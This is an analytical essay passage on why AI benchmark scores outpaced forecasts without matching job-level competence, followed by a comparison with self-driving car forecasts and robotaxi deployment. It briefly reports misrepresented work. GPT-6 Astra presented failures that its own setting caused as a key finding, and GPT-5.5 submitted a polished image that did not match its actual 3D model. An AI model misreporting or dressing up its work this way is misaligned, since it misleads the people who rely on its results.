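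Finally, benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to score. Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, and when Google's researchers read a sample of Minerva's correct answers, they found that about 8% rested on bad reasoning. Proofs are harder to fake, but they are also harder to mark. In tests by Balunovic and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 91% on four final-answer contests from 2025 (though OpenAI released it after the contests), while the best models scored just under 40% on the proofs of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is also harder than those contests, so the gap isn't all due to marking proofs instead of final answers.

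This kind of selection limits what anyone can infer from a score about other work, but it doesn't make the score wrong, and it can't explain why a forecast of that score missed. The pressure to select this way may be easing, because easy tests are running out. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, designers of new reasoning benchmarks must now give up at least one of four features, and easy grading is one of the four.

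### Faults that lower scores

Faulty tests can also make AI look worse than it is. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a bug to fix, and the fix must pass tests the model hasn't seen. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model couldn't solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults. In one, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct fixes.

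That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If an honest solver can't pass any of them, the highest honest score is about 84%, slightly below the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted for mid-2025. But the actual score was well below 84%, so the faults explain only part of the overprediction.

The same audit found contamination. OpenAI tested three leading models from different companies, and each could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible. The description of one of these tasks left out a requirement, but the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the requirement because it remembered a later version of the software.

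OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review flagged 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249. Models must be passing many of the broken tasks, because otherwise no score could exceed about 70%. Some of these tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. The AI-assisted review put 4.1% of all tasks in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% there.

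These faults can explain at most 30 of the 57 points, and only if models went from failing every broken task to passing every one. The other 27 points must have come from tasks that work properly, though an audit of test design can't show how much of that gain came from models recalling answers they had already seen.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models much the same. The original scores that forecasters tried to predict therefore understated what the models could do. Most of the problems are private, which limits contamination, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of it.

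### What remains of the surprise

Contamination can't explain good results on new problems. The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad vet its problems for originality, and AI systems reached gold-level performance on the 2025 problems, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely. The lower score that Balunovic and colleagues reported, just under 40%, came from models that the public could use, while the companies reached gold with systems they hadn't yet released.

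A model also can't memorise the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with settling the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. In August 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI was proving dozens of obscure theorems. She had predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The news at first convinced her that she had been wrong, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous. Successes like these can't replace a benchmark score, because they don't show how often AI tried and failed, but they do show that the models' mathematical ability isn't just recall.

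Coding scores from 2026 are the most suspect, partly because contamination seems to be getting worse. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. If each new model was trained on more of the test than the last, scores will rise faster than ability, and part of the increase a forecaster projects from the trend will come from contamination.

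Contamination could explain more of some earlier misses than of others. The 2022 MMLU result was 11 points above the forecast. Twin tests have found gaps that large on other benchmarks, so contamination could in principle explain the whole miss, though that is far from showing that it did.

Leaked questions explain little of the surprise on MATH. Subtracting 16 points, the largest gap from the twin tests above, would still leave Minerva at 34%, nearly three times the forecast. Between 2021 and 2025, the ratio of solved to failed MATH problems doubled about every five months on average, and going from 34% to 50% takes roughly one doubling. On this rough estimate, even after such a large correction, the score that forecasters expected in 2025 came about two and a half years early instead of three. The Olympiad result needs no correction for leaked questions.

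## Why can a system pass the tests and still not do the job?

Even when a benchmark has no leaked questions or faulty tests, a high score shows only that a system can do the benchmark's tasks, whereas the third step of the argument is about whole jobs. Whether the score is evidence about jobs depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is meant to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from machine-learning and language-processing conferences, a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

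Exam scores are fairly good evidence of how well people will do a job because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can pass a law exam can almost certainly also remember what a client said last week, notice that a document is missing and ask for it. Employers rely on these abilities without testing them. A language model may pass the same exam but lack some of them, so its score is weaker evidence of how well it would do the job.

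Most benchmark tasks are short and fully specified, and software grades the answers. Even tests that imitate paid work keep some of this simplicity. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined three such tests for Epoch AI. In all three, the system gets one fixed prompt and submits one set of results. People at work ask clients what they want and revise after feedback. They also have to know their company's policies and find the right file among many. One of the three, APEX-Agents, imitates some of this by adding duplicate files and half-finished projects for unrelated clients. Its tasks take bankers, consultants and lawyers about two hours on average, and the best score in February 2026 was 30%.

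### How small errors add up

Long jobs also require more reliability than short tests do. Suppose a job has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the system completes the job with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 50-step job | 200-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% |

These two systems would score 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps, but the better one would succeed about six times as often on a 200-step job. A benchmark on which every leading model scores near the top is therefore a poor guide to how well those models do long jobs.

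The independence assumption is usually wrong because mistakes cluster. A system that misreads its instructions will get many steps of that job wrong, but may do the next job perfectly. For a given average reliability, clustering leaves more jobs with no mistakes, so the formula gives too low a success rate. In the extreme case where all the mistakes fall in 1% of jobs, the system completes the other 99% however long they are.

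The formula also leaves out recovery. If a system notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, only (1 − p)(1 − r) of its steps leave an unrepaired mistake. A system with 99% reliability per step that repairs nine mistakes in ten completes 82% of 200-step jobs. If it repairs only half, it completes 37%. How much a system can repair depends a lot on the work, because a program crash is easier to notice than a report that looks good but answers the wrong question.

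If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, as this model assumes, METR's 80% time horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be about one sixty-ninth of it. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which would imply an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. But the highest 80% horizon of any AI system as of April 2026 was only 1.5 hours. Even the bottom of METR's interval for the 50% horizon, 5.3 hours, would imply an 80% horizon of 1.7 hours. The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so a system fails some short tasks and completes some much longer ones. A three-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system can do any three-hour piece of someone's work, especially since METR measures horizons on easily checked tasks.

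Whether 80% reliability is good enough depends partly on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and AI gets it right four times in five. If checking takes half an hour and the person redoes the failures, the task takes them 1.1 hours on average instead of three. If checking takes two and a half hours, the average rises to 3.1 hours, and the person might as well have done the task alone. Reliability also matters because a mistake that nobody notices could be as minor as a typo or serious enough to lead to a lawsuit.

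### Code that passes its tests

Software offers the most direct comparison between automatic scores and human judgement. Maintainers of open-source software read a proposed change before accepting it, but the SWE-bench Verified benchmark only runs tests on it. In a study by METR (March 2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written each one. All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

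They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions and accepted only 68% of them, even though the projects had accepted them all at the time. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. This reduced the average gap between the models' benchmark scores and their lower acceptance rates from 35 percentage points to 24. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions, but in other cases the change broke something else or didn't fix the bug.

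METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, so in terms of the reliability arithmetic, the study measured work with very little chance of recovering from a mistake. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations of models have since replaced it.

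METR has also tested whether AI helps when a skilled person is there to correct it. In a randomised trial from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so anyone who had predicted a speed-up from those scores would have been wrong.

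The result may no longer hold. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, which made the experiment less reliable. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. METR considers the new figures a likely lower bound on the effect and very weak evidence of its size.

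*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers were most likely to withhold those tasks from the experiment, so this supports METR's view that the true effect was larger. It doesn't show how much larger, since nobody has data on the missing tasks.

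### Whole pieces of work

Tests of whole assignments cover more of the economy than coding tests do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who have an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical-equipment company. The tasks take people about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's result with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

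The best models were already approaching professionals' quality on GDPval when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons with professionals' work and tied another 14%, according to Brand and Burnham. But GDPval doesn't measure competence at a whole job. If it did, AI could by then have done much of the desk work in the 44 occupations it covers. Brand and Burnham explain that the instructions contain or point to everything the system needs, so it doesn't have to search a cluttered office computer. Planning the work and agreeing on what it should be take up a good part of many jobs, but in GDPval both are finished before the task starts.

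On the Remote Labor Index, another benchmark of paid work, the best score in the same month was about 4%. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, mostly real jobs that freelancers had done through the website Upwork, including product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if a majority think that its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

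The best system in the first round succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. About 46% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupt or unusable files (some had several faults). One failure was an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

Much of the contrast with GDPval comes from the type of work, since models are better at text and spreadsheets than at video and 3D design. But the early systems were also poorly set up. Brand and Burnham report that the systems had one hour per project and used computers that lacked much of the relevant software.

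Later results came from a much better setup. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised drafts until it accepted them or the budget ran out. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%, though The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5. Fable 5 costs more to run, so its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

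Fable 5's 15.8% success rate may not make it worth trying on every project. If its successes were of average value, trying it on all of them would save about $100 per project in freelancers' fees, but each attempt could cost up to $150. Most attempts cost less than that, and a sensible client would use AI only on projects it does well. However, the savings could also be below $100, because the first successes were on cheaper projects than average. The best system in the original study completed 2.5% of the projects, which made up only 1.2% of the total value of all the projects.

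The Center for AI Safety also found that AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. If accumulating errors were the main problem, longer projects should fail more often, so missing skills probably matter more on this test. Current models can't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The best model had only about 38 successes, though, so a modest decline with length would be hard to detect.

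Scoring such work automatically is also difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about four earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than double the scores people gave them. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator that didn't match its crude 3D model, and a judge would have to open the 3D model to notice. The AI judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order. But if other AI judges also overrate the newest models the most, scores on the tests they mark will rise faster than the quality of the work.

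### Work with no fixed answer

A freelancer has a brief to check the result against, but researchers often have to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this part of the work with questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model differ from its training data. Since neither paper was public, the AI couldn't have seen the answers.

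Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The original authors reviewed the two resulting papers on the conference's six-point scale. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The AI did the engineering well. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for matters such as a software bug and a deadline extension. Its first ideas were similar to the authors' own, but it dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. It planned 42 hours of exploration on the personas question but settled on a method after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

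The AI could recognise many of the faults but not repair them. Its reviewer, a second copy of the AI that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The AI responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, although it needed different data or a new approach. The reliability arithmetic counted noticing and repairing a mistake as one event, but here the AI often only noticed the mistake. A similar reviewer did improve results on the Remote Labor Index, perhaps because a missing sound file is easier to fix than a badly chosen experiment.

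Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and had spent months on their own approach to the same question, which could have made them harsher. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it is improving a known measure, such as training speed, AI could speed it up a great deal while remaining poor at choosing questions.

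Twelve collaborators predicted the results before the experiment. Nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the AI to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, which was too pessimistic. But the median respondent gave the AI only a 30% chance of producing a paper that reviewers would at least weakly accept, which looks reasonable in hindsight. Someone who raised all their other forecasts after seeing the engineering succeed would have made their forecast about the paper less accurate.

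Epoch AI tried something similar with its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, marked AI output against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. If an employee had handed in the same work, every task would still have needed revision or been a failure. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

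### Is the gap closing?

People who put more trust in benchmarks can accept all these results but argue that the gap is only a delay. On the Remote Labor Index, the ratio of successes to failures rose about sevenfold in roughly eight months. At that pace, the success rate would pass 50% after another seven months and 90% after about sixteen. Some of the gain came from the better setup. If that alone had doubled the ratio, and only the models' own improvement continued, the times would be about ten months and two years. A trend drawn through so few results could easily be wrong, but it is hard to conclude from them that AI will need decades to do this kind of project.

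Usable work can also appear suddenly. Suppose a client needs a task to meet ten independent requirements. A system that meets each with 65% probability succeeds about 1% of the time. At 90% per requirement it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. We would therefore expect a long period in which AI output is nearly good enough but nobody can use it without corrections, followed by a quick change to usable output. But we would see the same long period if progress stalled at 90% per requirement, so we can't tell from such a period whether usable output is coming soon.

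METR's two developer trials also suggest that the gap is closing. The estimate for the original developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster in about a year. If I treat the two trials as independent samples, luck alone would produce a difference that large about one time in forty.

However, not all of the first trial's developers took part in the second, and the choice of tasks and the pay had also changed, so these differences, as well as luck, are possible alternative explanations.

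The evidence from the maintainers' reviews is less clear. Acceptance rates rose from one generation of models to the next, but benchmark scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster. METR calls this weak evidence that the gap between the two was widening. Among models that held the record when they came out, the difference was only 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. In one of the three software projects, the gap appeared to narrow.

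Epoch AI's test of its own work shows why such comparisons are difficult. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If researchers drop each task that AI masters, AI will keep failing the test however much it improves. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch has since tested met the standard for employees.

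The argument from missed forecasts depends less on the size of the gap between high scores and job-level competence than on whether that gap stays the same. If competence always follows high scores by two years, scores that arrive three years early bring competence forward by three years. But if competence depends on something that improves at its own pace, such as research judgement or the on-the-job learning Patel describes, early scores may bring it forward very little. The Remote Labor Index supports the first possibility for self-contained projects, because newer models with better benchmark scores also did better on it. But it leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team, so even a perfect score wouldn't settle the question for most jobs.

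## What was forecast for self-driving cars, and what happened?

Driving is a whole job, and companies have spent more than twenty years trying to automate it. Executives, analysts and researchers predicted when the companies would succeed. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

In March 2004, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best covered about 7 miles of the 142-mile course. When DARPA repeated the race in October 2005 on a 132-mile course, five vehicles finished. This was like a benchmark score rising from 5% to 100% in nineteen months, which would lead most people to bring their forecasts forward. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, did not open a paid driverless taxi service to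 the general public until fifteen years later, in the suburbs of Phoenix. The desert course had no pedestrians or traffic lights and a vehicle only had to finish once, whereas a taxi service has to complete thousands of trips a day among people who do unexpected things.

Forecasts of self-driving cars usually refer to a scale of automation from SAE, an engineering standards body. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4, nobody has to take over, though the car may work only in a particular area or in good weather. Level 5 removes those limits. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that no company claims to have reached level 5. Companies describe their robotaxis (taxis with no driver) as level 4, which Brooks considers slightly generous.

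### What executives promised

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and does not sell self-driving cars. He published dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. He also keeps a table of 20 predictions that industry executives made by about 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as early as 2018, and by Brooks's count none had come true.

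In 2021, Gizmodo reviewed several such promises. John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in 2016 that most Lyft trips would be in fully autonomous cars within five years. Wang Jin of the Chinese company Baidu said in 2015 that Baidu would be selling driverless cars to consumers by 2020. Ford had promised robotaxis with no steering wheel by 2021.

Other companies eventually did some of these things. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was giving free rides in vehicles with no steering wheel by 2025. In September 2026, Tesla began offering public rides in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). These launches came four or five years after Ford's date. Tesla has invited some customers to buy a Cybercab and plans the first deliveries for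 December, six years after Wang Jin's date. Zimmer's prediction is much further from coming true. Lyft's larger competitor Uber expects only about 700 fully driverless cars on its platform at the end of 2026, as Observer's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi Ramps Up Robotaxi Deals as Freight Revenue Jumps* (2026) reports.

Even promises for a few months ahead have failed. In October 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November he was talking about doubling the fleet, which Brooks calculates would bring it to 60.

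Executives are raising money and selling cars, so they have reasons to sound confident, and we can't assume they believed their own dates. But Business Insider, a news site that doesn't sell cars, was just as optimistic. In 2016 it forecast 10 million self-driving cars in use by 2020, according to Gizmodo, though that figure included partly autonomous cars. Business Insider also expected that 2019 would bring a car that could handle any road situation without human help.

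More modest predictions did better. Honda said in 2017 that it would have a level 3 car on the market by 2020, and it released one in March 2021. The consulting firm McKinsey wrote in 2017 that level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, at first only in some places, and that validating them might take years because they would have to handle so many uncommon situations. This is roughly what happened. Forecasts were most wrong about how soon cars that could drive themselves in one place would do so everywhere, or would carry most passengers.

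### What the industry expected

McKinsey has surveyed people in the industry every two years since 2021. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports that the dates respondents expected in the 2023 survey were two to three years later on average than in 2021. Its *Where to next?* reports that the dates had slipped by another one to two years by the 2025 survey. The expected dates therefore moved back by three to five years over four years, so the industry thought it was about as far from its goals in 2025 as it had thought it was in 2021.

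Between 2023 and 2025, the expected date for fully autonomous trucking slipped from 2031 to 2032, and the date for level 4 city driving in private cars from 2030 to 2032. McKinsey's article on the 2023 survey and its 2025 article both give 2030 for robotaxis at large scale, although the 2025 article says that this date had slipped from 2029.

These slips are changes in the forecasts, and we don't yet know which forecast was closest. If the expected date for robotaxis slipped by the average amount between 2021 and 2023, the first respondents expected them at large scale in about 2027 or 2028, which is still in the future. McKinsey's articles don't specify how many robotaxis would count as "large scale", so people may still disagree about the outcome then.

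Respondents also lowered their expectations for private cars. In 2023, 52% expected the mass market to move to level 3 or higher. In 2025, 39% did, while 49% expected that by 2035 the market would centre on systems that a driver has to supervise.

### What Brooks predicted

Most of Brooks's own forecasts give a year before which something will not happen. He predicted driverless taxis between fixed stops in one major US city no earlier than 2021, a wider service in 10 major cities no earlier than 2025, and in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. He predicted that taxis that could take passengers between any two points, even within a limited area, would come no earlier than 2032.

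A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. If robotaxis had never arrived, all of these forecasts would have held, and so would "no earlier than 2100". Brooks's good record against the executives is therefore less impressive than it looks. His forecasts are most informative where events come close to proving them wrong, and the clearest case is the one for 2032.

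In January 2025, Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032, eight years early. He doesn't count it as that service, partly because Waymo's cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they pick people up and drop them off, but mainly because people help the cars remotely. When a car can't handle a situation, it can contact a control centre, where someone looks at its camera images and tells it how to proceed. Brooks argues that the industry had promised cars that needed no such help, and that remote staff reduce the savings from removing the driver.

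SAE's definitions are more lenient, and allow a level 4 car to receive remote advice as long as it does the driving itself. But Brooks's point about savings depends on how often the cars need help, whatever the label. The companies don't advertise how often that is. He reports a belief that it happens every few miles.

Data from California's regulator suggest that help is rarer than that. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 206 miles. Nearly half of those miles had no passenger, so if the stops were spread evenly over all miles, about one passenger trip in 50 included a stop. The count may leave out requests that staff answered while the car kept moving, so Brooks could still be right about how often the cars request help.

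If each stop took five minutes of someone's time, Waymo would need about 150 hours of this work a day for all of California, where it provided about 44,000 rides a day that quarter. If a ride takes 20 minutes, human drivers would spend nearly 15,000 hours a day on the same rides, without counting the time between them. These durations are invented, but tripling the time per stop would barely change the comparison. San Francisco's service is close to what Brooks forecast for 2032, so his forecast was much too late as a prediction of when AI would replace taxi drivers' labour. It still stands as a prediction of when a car will drive without any human help.

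Brooks has also been too pessimistic over shorter periods. On 1 January 2026, he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service and that its taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. Eight months later, that taxi was carrying the public. He also thought Waymo had a good chance of doubling from five US cities to ten during 2026. It was in 15 by the end of October, according to Joshua Hong's Fortune article *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026).

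Waymo itself had been too optimistic. In February, when it operated in six US metropolitan areas, it said new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, some abroad. By the end of October, it had added about nine in the United States.

### Where robotaxis stand in late 2026

Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, and more than 400,000 in February 2026. The number doubled three times in 21 months. Waymo later reported more than 500,000.

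Growth has been slower in California, where Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026. That was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but at that rate, rides take about 20 months to double instead of seven. Total rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third. Hubbard notes that the drop coincided with a pause in freeway service that lasted until the end of July.

Waymo doesn't publish the exact size of its fleet (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). The best indication of its size is a May 2026 recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*).

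Those vehicles often drive empty. Waymo's cars in California drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, 18% more than in the second, but 47.9% of those miles were without a rider, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them in the wrong places. The data don't show which of these explanations is right.

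Waymo's profitability is also hard to judge from outside because Alphabet combines Waymo's results with those of several other businesses. Together, Waymo and these businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

In November, Tesla had 1,507 automated vehicles registered in Texas, compared with Waymo's 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registered vehicles aren't necessarily carrying passengers, however. Tesla says its robotaxis have driven 10 million autonomous miles, but it hasn't said whether this includes miles with a human supervisor. Waymo had passed 200 million by August, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

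Chinese companies operate on a similar scale. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October, although it was only testing in some of them, including London (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). Its cars drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter, roughly two thirds of what Waymo drove in California alone. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year (Pony AI, 2026, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*).

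All this is still small compared with how much people travel. Stephanie Brinley, an automotive analyst, told Observer that robotaxis were too few to affect what Americans pay to get around. She doesn't expect them to change most households' costs drastically in the next five to ten years.

### Why it took so long

A self-driving car can handle nearly everything it meets and still not be ready, because a large fleet regularly meets rare situations. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a situation that comes up once in a million miles about once in 80 years, while Waymo's cars in California would meet it two or three times a week. There are a great many such situations, and a fix for one may not help with others.

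Some problems also come back after Waymo thinks it has fixed them. In May 2026, a Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and the company recalled its vehicles and updated their software. Another Waymo later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, heavy rain left several Waymos blocking streets in San Francisco, and the company paused its service there. Brooks describes a smaller case outside his house, where a Waymo did not recognise that a nine-foot load was sticking out of the back of a delivery truck. It repeatedly tried to squeeze past, and he stood in its way until it stopped trying to pass.

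Companies also have to show that their cars are safe enough, which takes a lot of driving. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives d miles without a death is e^(−rd), which falls to 5% when d is about 3/r. At the human death rate, that is around 250 million miles, so even a company with no deaths would need to drive about that far to show, at the usual 95% standard, that its cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles, so nobody who promised driverless cars for 2020 could have had this kind of evidence in time.

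Minor collisions are more common than fatal ones, so their rate can be measured sooner. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, counting any contact however slight. That was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. But the rate of minor collisions is only a rough guide to the rate of fatal ones, and a short record is weak evidence about either. Tesla announced in July that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At Waymo's rate, a fleet would have only about two collisions of any kind over that distance, and most of them would probably not be notable.

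Remote staff probably helped shorten the delay, because they let Waymo start before its cars could handle everything alone. But Waymo needs enough of them for its worst day, and the average is a poor guide to that number. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were dark. Some cars sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked the streets. Waymo suspended the service in the area and then changed the software to make the cars more decisive. It also relies on people near the cars, paying gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

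Respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey said cost is now the industry's biggest problem, ahead of regulation and liability. They estimated that a city robotaxi needs more than $3 billion of software investment before it is ready for the market. The vehicles also have to be affordable, and Brooks wrote in 2018 that one of his forecasts depended on when sensors became cheap enough. Some costs are falling. Tesla is offering the Cybercab for $29,990 plus a monthly subscription, and Pony AI says insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. But when robotaxis drive nearly half their miles empty, each paid mile has to cover the cost of almost two. Brinley thinks operators still have to prove that a robotaxi is cheaper than paying a driver.

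In 2023, about 60% of McKinsey's respondents named regulation as the main bottleneck. Permits do hold some services back. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego in mid-August 2026, and Waymo opened there about two weeks later. In November, the state's motor vehicle department barred the company from freeways after three of its cars drove into a construction zone (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere.

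In the freeway case, though, the regulator was reacting to the cars' mistakes, so the ban is hardly a separate cause of delay. Texas is a better test of whether regulation caused the delay, because it restricts driverless cars less than most states. Waymo didn't open its robotaxi service in Austin until 2025, and Tesla's service there began that year with an employee in the front passenger seat. If permits had been the main obstacle, Texas should have had robotaxis years earlier.

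People sometimes also blame the accident that ended Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. Brooks writes that the company was not entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended Cruise's operations later that year and closed the company in December 2024.

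The accident removed one of the two leading American companies but explains little of the overall delay. Respondents to McKinsey's 2023 survey, carried out in the summer before the accident, had already pushed their dates back by two to three years. Waymo kept operating, and its weekly rides have grown about tenfold since May 2024.

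## Does the self-driving case carry over to other kinds of AI?

Engineers got cars to drive well in demonstrations, then spent many years on the small share of situations that the cars still handled badly. If other kinds of AI follow the same pattern, today's benchmark scores are like a good demonstration drive. Forecasters could then have greatly underpredicted the scores and still have predicted the right date, or even too early a date, for AI to do whole jobs.

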